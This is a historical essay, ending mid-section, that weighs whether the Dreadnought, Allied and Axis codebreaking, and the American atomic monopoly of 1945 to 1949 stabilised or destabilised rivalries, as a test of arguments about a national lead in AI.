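# Did Technological Monopolies Held by One Power Produce Stability or Instability?

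## The question and how the cases can answer it

A military technological monopoly is a period in which only one state has a working weapon or intelligence technology that its rivals want. The best-known one lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Strategists have disagreed ever since about whether such periods make war less likely, and artificial intelligence has revived the disagreement. One camp holds that a democratic lead in AI would deter rivals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American AI company, urges the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and warns that a neck-and-neck race would be destabilising. The other camp holds that a rival who saw such a lead coming would be frightened into acting rashly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the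 Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the leaders of China and Russia would not stand by as an American monopoly on power drew near.

Both camps cite the years after the United States built the atomic bomb. Elon Musk has said that the country could then have taken over almost any other, but instead helped rebuild Europe and Japan. In a post reprinted on Joe Huffman's blog as *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb* (2026), a social-media user cited that remark as a reason to want only America to hold the power that AI will bring. Hendrycks and Schmidt argue that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly was destabilising, and that calm came only once each side could destroy the other.

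The argument can also be tested on other cases. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every other warship afloat, including most of Britain's own fleet. British and American codebreakers read German and Japanese messages during the Second World War. From 1972 American aircraft used precision-guided bombs and missiles, which steer themselves or are steered to the target by a crew, in numbers that no rival could match for decades.

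### Terms

A monopoly ends when a rival has a working version of the technology. A lead means that one state has more of a technology, or a better version of it, than rivals that also have it or soon will. The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, but the United States still had a lead during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, rightly asks on which capabilities the leader is ahead, by how much, and for how long. A country could have the best AI model in the world and still trail in factories, electricity or engineers.

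The largest imaginable lead, one big enough to dominate all rivals, is called a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like it from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But historians disagree about whether the United States gained such an advantage from its four-year monopoly on the bomb.

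"Stability" causes more trouble than any other word in the debate, since people use it for three different conditions.

- No war between the leader and the rival. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, so by this test the whole Cold War was stable.
- Few dangerous crises. By this test the years 1961 and 1962, with their confrontations over Berlin and Cuba, were very unstable, although no war followed.
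- No arms race. The 1970s were calmer than the 1960s, yet both powers spent them fitting several warheads to each of their missiles.

Hendrycks and Schmidt call the Cold War a "tense but stable standoff", using "stable" to mean the absence of war. Judged by warhead counts, the same decades would be one of the least stable periods on record.

Deterrence uses a threat to stop a rival from acting. The American promise to defend West Germany, with nuclear weapons if necessary, was meant to keep the Soviet army where it was. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, uses a threat to make a rival change what it is already doing. In October 1962 President Kennedy blockaded Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it had placed there. Compellence is usually harder because the rival has to back down in public.

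A preventive war is an attack now on a rival whom the attacker expects to be stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before the reactor had started up, was a single strike of this kind. A pre-emptive strike is an attack on a rival whom the attacker believes is about to attack. The textbook example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether an Egyptian attack was coming. Political scientists trace preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a bargain that would suit both sides may fail. Iraq, for example, could not have made a binding promise in 1981 about what it would do if it had a bomb in 1990.

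Writers on AI often confuse pre-emptive and preventive attacks. Hendrycks and Schmidt speak of "preemptive sabotage" against a rival's AI project. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes a state with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, attacking "preemptively" before its rivals develop it. Both scenarios are preventive. The difference matters because pre-emption requires signs of an imminent attack, while prevention requires only a forecast, and forecasts of other countries' technology have often been wrong.

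### Five questions

The claim that a technological lead keeps the peace combines several claims, and a case can support one while contradicting another. Five questions separate them.

1. Did the lead restrain the rival? It is not enough that the rival stayed quiet. Somebody has to show that its leaders wanted to act and that the lead was the reason they did not, and the best place to look is the rival's own archives. A bomb did not prevent an invasion that nobody had planned.

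2. Did the lead win concessions? This is compellence, and here evidence is easier to find, because a demand and an answer leave dates and documents. They can still mislead. The Soviet Union did take its missiles out of Cuba, but Kennedy had promised not to invade the island and had privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, set out to refute theorists who say that the United States needs nuclear superiority in order to compel other powers. If Preble and Ruiz are right about warheads, anyone who expects concessions from an AI lead has to explain why AI would be different.

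3. Was the leader tempted to attack, or to use force more freely elsewhere? Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recalls that Americans seriously discussed using their monopoly to establish unchallengeable dominance. A temptation that leaders resisted produces no event, so the evidence lies in memoranda and minutes. The second half of the question is easy to forget. A power that refrains from attacking its main rival may still fight weaker states more readily, and a historian who watches only the two great powers will miss it.

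4. Did the rival act out of fear? Fear can show itself in a crash programme to catch up, in sabotage, in war, or in a more nervous military posture. Much depends on whether the rival has a secure second strike, nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes what happens when that security weakens: a state that might lose its weapons to a surprise attack edges towards hair-trigger alert, and has to treat ambiguous signs as real ones. The leader need not intend any attack for this to happen.

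5. How long did the lead last, compared with the forecasts? The time between the first state's working version of a technology and the second state's is the catch-up interval. For the atomic bomb it was four years and six weeks. The forecast matters as much as the fact, because leaders act on what they expect. A government that counts on ten years and gets four has put off negotiations it should have started, while a government that expects its lead to vanish next year has a reason to use it now.

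### What a handful of cases can show

There are few cases, and they differ in almost every respect. The country with the monopoly also tends to be ahead in other ways. In 1945 the United States had the bomb, but it also had the world's largest economy and navy, and the Soviet Union had just lost more than twenty million people. If Soviet leaders were cautious in 1946, we cannot calculate how much of that caution was due to the bomb and how much to exhaustion.

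The cases also come to mind because of what followed them. People remember the *Dreadnought* because a world war broke out eight years later, and the atomic monopoly because the Cold War came after it. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship, *Gloire*, in 1859, and Britain replied with the bigger and faster *Warrior* a year later. An invasion scare and a building race followed, but no war, and few people outside naval history cite the episode. A list without any such cases would make technological leads look more consequential than they are.

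The historian Adam Tooze also suspects a bias towards comfort. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) observes that people who turn to history for orientation tend to pick stories that ended tolerably, such as the defeat of fascism or the superpowers' management of the nuclear arms race. The precedent they choose then leads them to a reassuring conclusion before they have looked at the evidence.

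We can't observe how 1945 to 1949 would have gone without the American bomb. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, collects warnings about this kind of problem in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The philosopher Toby Ord notes there that history supplies no direct counterfactuals, and the researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point to the difficulty of learning from a single case and to possible bias in the surviving record. We can partly make up for this by checking whether the rival behaved differently after the lead ended, or in places where the lead mattered little, and by reading what officials predicted before they knew the outcome.

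The historical record is weakest for secret leads. Britain and the United States hid the extent of their wartime codebreaking until the 1970s, so for almost thirty years historians explained battles without knowing one of the main reasons for their outcomes. Other such leads are presumably still secret. A secret lead can win a war, but it cannot deter a rival who does not know about it.

The cases are therefore better at refuting general claims than at proving them. One monopoly that failed to win concessions is enough to disprove the claim that monopolies reliably win them. The strongest support the cases can give a general claim is a pattern that recurs across battleships, codes and bombs, even though the circumstances differed each time.

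### How far AI resembles the bomb

The nuclear case dominates the argument about AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) counts more than fifty other analogies, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, and concludes that the nuclear analogy has prevailed. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to acquire advanced AI. The US energy secretary has called the current race "Manhattan Project 2".

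Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and violent uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale. They usually object that AI is software, which is hard to inspect, that it develops faster, that private companies lead it, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Most of the scholars also decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and most of its uses are civilian.

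Hatz still finds the comparison useful despite these differences. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, widens the range of policies that people will consider, and supplies warnings. One warning concerns the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not regard any AI proposal that locks in one nation's advantage as fair. Other work in the review gives some support to advocates of a lead. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found it particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

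Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (*AI and the A-bomb*, 2024) think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. They grant one useful similarity: a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model requires compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them for training and use. In 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's compute. But there is no line between peaceful and dangerous AI like the one between reactor fuel and bomb fuel, and in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models while governments built two.

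Two of the differences that Klyman and Piliero list between AI and nuclear weapons affect how much a lead is worth and how long it lasts. The first is that the advantages of AI do not plateau. A state that can already destroy its rival's cities gains little from another thousand warheads, but a better AI model may still be worth having, which would make an AI lead more valuable than a nuclear one. But AI is also often openly available, which would make the lead shorter, because a rival can download a model somewhat behind the best, as nobody could do with a bomb.

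The effect of a monopoly also depends on whether states can tell who is ahead. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls that Western aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within weeks, and that some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had the bomb. He expects superintelligence to have no equivalent of the filters, and its effects to spread through an economy more slowly than the news from Hiroshima spread through the world. This slightly weakens both the case for stability and the case for instability. A rival that cannot tell it is behind will not be deterred, and one that wrongly believes it is far behind may panic needlessly.

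The bomb also belonged to a government, whereas the leader in AI is a state together with several competing companies. Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful for showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, an American president in one case and the head of an AI company in the other. Gibbons thinks the analogy fails for public release, because the harm from an AI model comes later, when some of its many users use it maliciously. Nuclear weapons have no parallel to that. Tooze cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. An American government that wanted to slow its own AI programme would have to reckon with investors as well as with China.

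## Battleships and broken codes, 1906 to 1945

Admiral Sir John Fisher, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the Royal Navy, had HMS *Dreadnought* in commission by December 1906. He wanted the whole world to see the new battleship and counted on her to make rival navies hesitate. Over the next forty years, British and American codebreakers gained leads that lasted only as long as their rivals did not know about them. These cases test whether a lead can calm a rival, both when it is visible and when it is hidden.

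### A ship that outdated its own fleet

A typical battleship of 1905 had four 12-inch guns, many smaller ones and a top speed of about 18 knots. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns and made 21 knots with steam turbines, which no battleship had used before. The guns mattered because gunners expected to fight at longer ranges, 6,000 yards or more, partly to stay clear of torpedoes. At that distance they had to wait for their shells to land and then correct their aim by the splashes. Splashes from smaller guns hid those from the big ones, so a ship with a single calibre of heavy gun could correct its aim more quickly. *Dreadnought*'s three extra knots also let her captain choose the range.

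Other navies had the same idea. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a sketch of such a ship in 1903. Japan laid down the *Satsuma* five months before *Dreadnought* and meant to give her twelve 12-inch guns, but ran short of guns and fitted only four. American designers were at work in 1904, though their government did not order its first two ships until March 1906. Britain's monopoly rested on fast shipbuilding, and nobody in London could expect it to last long. Portsmouth dockyard stockpiled material in advance, worked its men 69 hours a week, and sent *Dreadnought* to sea a year and a day after laying her keel.

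Britain also lost an advantage when the new type of battleship appeared, because it owned far more of the older ones than anyone else. In a 1907 letter to King Edward VII, reprinted in *Memories* (Fisher, 1919), Fisher reported that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, had described the British navy as four times as strong as the German. Sir Frederick Richards, a former First Sea Lord, complained that the Admiralty had in effect scrapped the entire British fleet at the height of its power. Germany had no hope of catching up in the older battleships, but it was one ship behind in the new type.

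In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Ross describes the historian John Brooks's case against Fisher. The Admiralty had traditionally let other navies introduce radical novelties, then used Britain's bigger shipyards to outbuild them. Brooks argues that by going first, Fisher demanded a response from Germany and risked the very rivalry he wanted to avoid, when another cautious improvement on the old type would have kept Britain as safe and delayed the race. Ross thinks Brooks starts from the wrong premise. Fisher believed that submarines and torpedo craft were driving battleships out of narrow seas, and he wanted to defend the empire with submarines and fast, lightly armoured battlecruisers. On this reading, *Dreadnought* was a trial of turbines and uniform guns, and Fisher may have rushed her construction to stun rivals into postponing their own programmes. Ross explains Fisher's motives better than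 Brooks does, but Brooks's complaint about the effect on Germany holds up well.

For a while Germany hesitated, as Fisher had wanted. He told the King in 1907 that Germany had not begun a battleship or a big cruiser for eighteen months, and that *Dreadnought* had "paralysed" it. Bigger German ships would not fit through the Kiel Canal, which joins the Baltic to the North Sea, and Fisher put the cost of enlarging the canal and dredging the harbours at twelve and a half million pounds. But in July 1907 a German yard laid down *Nassau*, with twelve 11-inch guns and old-fashioned piston engines, and the navy commissioned her on 1 October 1909. Germany had taken two years and ten months to catch up. By then German ministers had also sped up the building programme. The naval law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and that of 1908 for four a year over the next four years.

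### "Copenhagening" the German fleet

In 1807 Britain attacked neutral Denmark, bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet for fear that Napoleon would take it. A century later many Germans expected Britain to do the same at Kiel, their main Baltic base. Steinberg's *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966) is about this fear, and Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) calls it a regular theme of German popular culture.

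In late 1904, a year before the dockyard laid *Dreadnought*'s keel, Sir John Fisher reportedly told the King over dinner that two British ships could draw up on either side of each German one at Kiel and lead it off, as a policeman leads off a drunk. The King is supposed to have replied that he must be mad. Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, wrote to the prime minister that Fisher had meant it. Dunley (2015), in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908*, disagrees with Selborne. He found not even a cursory study of such an attack in the Admiralty's records, and he points out that Fisher, a secretive man, told the story to a journalist he had only just met. Dunley concludes that Fisher wanted the threat to reach Berlin and frighten the German leadership out of war.

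Fisher's own memoir contradicts this. In it he claims to have seriously urged the King to seize the German fleet while it was easy, and laments that Britain had no Pitt or Bismarck to give the order. The memoir is poor evidence. Fisher wrote it after a war that had killed millions, when it suited him to say he had been right and ignored, and he justified the idea by saying that Britain had seven dreadnoughts ready for battle in May 1907, when it had one. Selborne's letter is harder to explain away, because he knew Fisher and wrote at the time. Whatever Fisher intended, he never drew up a plan and no government considered one, so the temptation to preventive war was weak.

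The Germans could not know that, and just before Christmas 1904 Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the British ambassador that many Germans expected a British attack. He wrote privately the next day that Kaiser Wilhelm II and responsible military men had believed it too. The Kaiser ordered quiet preparations for a British attack in the spring and overruled Count Schlieffen, the army's chief of staff, to set aside troops for seizing Denmark. British officials reacted with disbelief. Dunley records that the German ambassador in London wrote home that the British "do not realise that we fear them".

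Dunley judges that Fisher's deterrence worked, and his best evidence comes from the crisis over Morocco, where Germany was trying to break up the new understanding between Britain and France. Some German leaders saw the conference of early 1906 as a good moment for war. The Kaiser instead ordered his diplomats to accept the French demands, saying that neither the artillery nor the navy was fit to fight. He named the artillery first, so the Royal Navy deserves only part of the credit. British naval superiority had achieved less a year earlier. Théophile Delcassé, the French foreign minister, had to resign in June 1905 under German pressure despite British backing, and the German diplomat Friedrich von Holstein joked that the French were noticing that English ships had no wheels.

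Fear also made the Kaiser more adventurous. Hoping to close the Baltic to the British, he talked Tsar Nicholas II into a defensive alliance at Björkö in July 1905, which the Russian government soon dropped, and his staffs drafted plans to violate Danish neutrality. All of this came before *Dreadnought* was in service, so his alarm came from Britain's whole fleet and Fisher's talk.

The same fear shaped Tirpitz's planning. The historian Dirk Bönker explains in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) that Tirpitz wanted two capital ships for every three British ones. He thought a fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive battle in the North Sea, and so would deter Britain and push it to accept Germany as an equal. Until then, the fleet would be too weak to deter Britain but strong enough to invite attack. Tirpitz called these years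 the danger zone, and wanted to get through them by building steadily and avoiding a confrontation. *Dreadnought* lengthened the danger zone because Germany now needed bigger ships, a wider canal and deeper harbours. When the Kaiser met his military chiefs in December 1912, General Helmuth von Moltke wanted war soon, before Germany's enemies grew stronger. Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months, and the enlarged canal opened in June 1914.

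### The scare of 1909

In March 1909 the British panicked. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, told the House of Commons that Germany was building ships faster. The Spectator (1909) summarised his evidence: the Germans had ordered four ships of the 1909 programme the previous autumn, had already laid one keel, and might have seventeen dreadnoughts instead of thirteen by April 1912. According to a cabled report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, McKenna predicted that in 1911 Britain would have sixteen ships and Germany thirteen, rather than the nine he had earlier expected Germany to have. He also admitted that the government did not know how fast Germany was building, though it had thought it did. The Opposition took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". The Liberal government, which had won office promising economy and social reform, had asked for four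 ships, with four more if necessary. In July it agreed to all eight.

The forecast was wrong. In a speech that an MP quoted back at him in Hansard (1910), McKenna had expected the ships of Germany's 1908 programme to be ready by the autumn of 1910. The official German dates, which Hansard printed a year after the scare, ran from June to August 1911. In April 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service. Britain had the world's largest navy and an industrial economy to match, yet a guess about German shipyards was enough to make ministers double their building programme. The extra ships gave Britain a lead that Germany could not close. By Bönker's count, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers built or building when war broke out, and Germany had 26.

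### Did the naval race help cause the war?

Britain kept its lead in warships but still went to war with Germany in August 1914. Historians disagree about how far the naval race contributed. Bönker holds that it did not cause the decision to go to war. Politicians had learned to set the issue aside, and clear-headed observers in both countries had seen almost from the start that Germany could not win the race. But he thinks the race poisoned relations, and that losing it fed a panic among German elites about their country's future as a world power. He calls that panic a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914.

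Many historians of the Royal Navy give the Anglo-German naval race even less weight. They point out that until well after 1906 British planners worried more about their older rivals, France and Russia, and the cost of policing an empire than about Germany. Other scholars, mostly those who study German policy, insist that Tirpitz's challenge was serious and the competition real.

The timing favours those who doubt that the naval race led directly to war. If battleships had been driving Britain and Germany to war, it would most likely have come in 1909 or during the second Moroccan crisis of 1911. By 1913 Germany was shifting money from its navy to its army, and British and German diplomats were working together to contain the wars in the Balkans. The crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans, and Russia was the rising power German generals feared most. They expected its army to be too strong to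 beat by about 1917.

The battleships did, however, contribute to the war in one concrete way. To keep ahead of Germany in the North Sea, Britain brought battleships home from the Mediterranean, and in 1912 it reached an understanding with France that the French fleet would concentrate in the Mediterranean. This left no fleet guarding France's northern coast. On 2 August 1914, two days before declaring war, the British government promised to protect that coast against the German navy. The promise tied Britain to one side before Germany invaded Belgium, though the invasion did more to win cabinet and public support for war.

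### Leads that nobody could show

*Dreadnought* could frighten the Kaiser because he could read about her in the newspapers. A codebreaking lead cannot be used to frighten a rival, because the threat would reveal that the rival's codes had been broken. The rival would then change them, and the lead would be lost.

British codebreakers dealt with this difficulty in 1917. On 16 January the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram for his envoy in Mexico. If the United States entered the war, Germany would offer Mexico an alliance and help it recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The message travelled over an American diplomatic cable that President Woodrow Wilson had let the Germans use for peace talks. The cable passed through Britain, where Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking office, was tapping it.

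Captain Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, wanted the Americans to see the Zimmermann telegram without Germany learning that its code was broken or Wilson learning that Britain was reading American cables. His agents obtained the copy that the German embassy in Washington had forwarded to Mexico City in an older code. The British gave the Americans that version, which looked as if it had been stolen in Mexico. American newspapers printed it on 1 March 1917, Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was genuine, and Congress declared war on 6 April. German submarine attacks on American ships probably mattered more to that decision, but the telegram helped bring the United States into the war on Britain's side, and the Germans blamed its exposure on a leak across the Atlantic.

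Ten years later Stanley Baldwin's government was less careful. In May 1927, to justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union, Baldwin read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in the House of Commons. Moscow switched to one-time pads, which use each key only once and cannot be broken if clerks follow the rules. Britain could no longer read the most important Soviet diplomatic messages.

During the Second World War the Allies went to great trouble to avoid such a mistake. Polish mathematicians had worked out the wiring of the German Enigma cipher machine in 1932 and shared what they knew with Britain and France in July 1939. From 1941 codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British centre, were reading the orders of German submarines quickly enough to steer convoys around them. Commanders had to make it look as if they had got their information some other way. Before attacking a supply convoy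 to North Africa, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft where the convoy's crew could see it. In June 1941, when the Royal Navy hunted down the supply ships that had supported the battleship *Bismarck*, the Admiralty left two off the target list so that the losses would look like luck. British warships came across both by accident and captured or sank them. The Germans investigated and decided that Enigma was safe.

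German codebreakers also had a lead. Through much of 1942 and into the summer of 1943, they read the cipher that the Allies used to route Atlantic convoys, in some periods a large majority of its messages, though often too late to act. They had the advantage for most of 1942 because German submarines had adopted a new Enigma machine in February that Bletchley could not break until December. That year German submarines sank more than six million tons of Allied shipping. The British discovered, partly from decrypted German messages, that their cipher had been broken, and replaced it in June 1943. Each navy had believed itself secure while the other was reading its orders, so neither could have known who was ahead, and the other side's skill did not deter either from its strategy.

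Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, guessed that the Allies shortened the war by at least two years by reading Enigma messages.

### Knowing what a rival will accept

A secret lead might still make relations more stable in another way. Negotiations fail partly because each side hides how far it will go. A government that can read the other side's instructions to its negotiators knows which demands the other side will accept and which would end the talks.

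The Washington naval conference, which opened in November 1921, is the best example. Britain, the United States and Japan were starting a new dreadnought race, and the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed to stop it by fixing their battle fleets in the ratio 10 to 10 to 6. Japan insisted on 7. In New York, Herbert Yardley's small bureau, known to its staff as the Black Chamber, was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. On 28 November Tokyo told them to avoid a clash with the Americans and British, to try for 6.5, and as a last resort to accept 6 if the powers agreed not to build new fortifications in the western Pacific. Hughes held out for 6. In December Japan accepted that ratio, with the clause on fortifications, and kept a new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped.

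The decrypts gained the Americans perhaps 52,500 tons of battleship tonnage, or a battleship and a half, which was the difference between a Japanese ratio of 7 and one of 6 under the final treaty. Hughes might have held out anyway, and Tokyo had its own reasons to settle, since the navy was consuming about a third of the Japanese budget. But because Hughes knew Tokyo's limit, he did not have to choose between conceding needlessly and risking a breakdown in the talks. For over a decade, none of the three powers built battleships beyond the treaty's limits. This was a calmer outcome than *Dreadnought* had produced, and Hughes achieved it by bargaining, with the decrypts only making him more confident.

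The codebreaking also caused trouble later. Henry Stimson, a later secretary of state, thought the practice dishonourable and withdrew his department's money in 1929, which closed the bureau. Yardley, out of work in the Depression, published the story in 1931 as *The American Black Chamber*. The book sold better in Japan than in the United States. Japanese opponents of the treaty, who had always called the ratio a humiliation, could now say that the Americans had cheated to get it. Embarrassed officials in Tokyo tightened their ciphers and moved towards cipher machines. In 1933 Congress passed a law to stop Yardley from publishing a second book. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Its navy had wanted to leave for years, and the book was at most one grievance among many.

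American codebreakers regained their lead in September 1940, when they broke the cipher machine that Japanese diplomats used, which they called Purple. By November 1941 the secretary of state, now Cordell Hull, was again reading Tokyo's final terms before its envoys presented them. This did not help as it had in 1921, when there was a ratio of warships that both governments could accept. The United States now wanted Japan out of China, and Japan wanted American oil without leaving China, so reading the telegrams could not produce an agreement. It may have made matters worse. Defence lawyers at the Tokyo war crimes trial later showed that American translators had made some of the Japanese instructions sound more devious than they were. On 22 November Tokyo told its envoys that after the 29th things were "automatically going to happen". Hull and his colleagues read the message and understood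 that war was close, but nothing in the diplomatic traffic named Pearl Harbor.

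## What the American atomic monopoly achieved, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic bomb, like *Dreadnought*, was no secret. Newspapers had reported it around the world by 7 August 1945, but hardly anyone knew how many bombs the United States had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Brien McMahon, the senator who had drafted most of the American law on atomic energy, complained that only a few officials could say whether the country owned "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The size of the stockpile was almost as secret as the work at Bletchley Park, which suited the United States because the stockpile was small.

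### Bombs in pieces

The official count of American nuclear weapons comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet that made the 1949 figure public only in the 1990s. Historians also use a higher series from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that spent decades reconstructing the history of nuclear arsenals.

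| Year | Official count | NRDC count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two series probably differ because they refer to different dates. NRDC counts at the end of the calendar year, while the official figures from 1946 onwards fit a count on 30 June, when the government's financial year then ended. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, a student essay on the early bomber force, gives barely fifty bombs for June 1948, and the two series combined in date order rise without a break from the middle of 1946. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, warn that historical tables often leave out the time of year. The United States therefore had about two hundred bombs when the Soviet Union tested its own at the end of August 1949.

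For most of the monopoly, American atomic bombs were stored as sets of parts, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission withheld from the air force. In April 1947 there were probably enough parts for only seven complete bombs, and nobody had assembled any of them. A year later, a crew of 39 still needed nearly two days to assemble one, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, political scientist Paul Avey's chapter on Stalin's behavior during the monopoly. Avey also writes that until the middle of 1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb. All were B-29s from a single group at Roswell, New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad.

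American war plans called for far more than this force could deliver. The air force's Broiler plan of 1947 called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. According to Battle, its planners had so little access to the stockpile figures that they assumed at least a hundred bombs would be ready. They also accepted that some B-29 crews would not have enough fuel to return.

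The crews were not ready either. In September 1948 the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who had flown more than a hundred hours with Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic bombing, reported that its training was out of date. General Curtis LeMay took command the next month. His staff showed him excellent practice scores, but *The SAC Mentality* (Deaile, 2015) explains that the crews had earned them by flying at half the height they would need in war and aiming at radar reflectors in the open sea. In mid-January 1949 LeMay ordered the whole command to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from 30,000 feet. He later called it "just about the darkest night in American aviation history" and said that not one aircraft had finished the mission as planned.

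LeMay had an interest in making the force he inherited look bad. The command's official history is milder, as Meilinger (2014) points out in *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command*, but still damning. In one group of fifteen bombers, six turned back and three could not drop because their radar failed. The average miss was about two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy its target.

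The force improved quickly, but mostly after the monopoly had ended. In April 1950 Montgomery (1950), LeMay's director of operations, reported that half of the command's 512 bombers could carry atomic bombs.

The Soviet Union was much stronger on the ground. Avey cites estimates that it had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. The British reckoned in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster about ten in Europe. Some American estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, since many Soviet divisions were under strength and American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the fighting power of an American infantry division. Even so, the Western armies could not have held. American officials expected the Red Army to overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some analysts said two.

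In May 1949 a committee working for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the war that planners expected to follow: the Western armies would retreat to Britain and North Africa, bomb for months or years, and then fight their way back into Europe as they had in 1944. The United States could do terrible damage to Soviet cities and the Soviet Union could take western Europe, and neither could prevent the other from doing so.

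### Hokkaido, Iran and the Turkish Straits

Stalin first tested the American monopoly on 16 August 1945, a week after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he asked President Harry Truman to let Soviet troops occupy the northern half of Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands. Truman refused. On 27 August the Soviet command forbade any ship or aircraft to go towards Hokkaido, to avoid "conflicts and misunderstandings with the allies". Stalin gave up a zone he had not been promised and kept what Roosevelt had granted him at the Yalta conference in February, including southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands.

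The timing suggests that the bomb mattered, but the order does not mention it, and a large American army was about to land in Japan anyway. The bomb may have kept Stalin out of Hokkaido by ending the war early, whether or not it frightened him. *80 Years with the Bomb* (Preble, 2025) follows the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who think that after the first test Truman wanted a quick Japanese surrender partly to limit how much territory Stalin could seize.

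The dispute over Iran was more serious. Soviet and British troops had occupied the country in 1941, and both governments had agreed to leave by 2 March 1946. Soviet troops stayed in the north after the British left, protecting separatist governments there while Moscow pressed for an oil concession. Iran complained to the new United Nations, with American support, but also promised Moscow the concession. The Soviet troops had left by May, and Stalin did not send them back when the Iranian parliament rejected the oil agreement the following year.

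Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have searched the American records and found none. Better evidence of why Soviet troops left comes from a letter Stalin wrote on 8 May 1946 to Ja'far Pishevari, the separatist leader he was abandoning. Stalin said that keeping troops in Iran made it harder for the Soviet Union to demand that Britain and the United States take their own troops out of other countries. He would hardly have told a client that he was afraid, so the letter doesn't rule out fear of the atomic bomb as a motive. But it does give a reason for leaving that is unrelated to the bomb, and the oil agreement was another.

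Also in 1946, Stalin wanted a share in the defence of the Turkish Straits, the passage from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean, which would have meant Soviet bases on Turkish soil. On 7 August Moscow sent Turkey a formal demand and moved modest forces in the region. Truman decided within days to resist, by war if necessary, and sent an aircraft carrier to the Mediterranean. Turkey refused, Ankara and Moscow exchanged more notes, and by late autumn the demand had lapsed.

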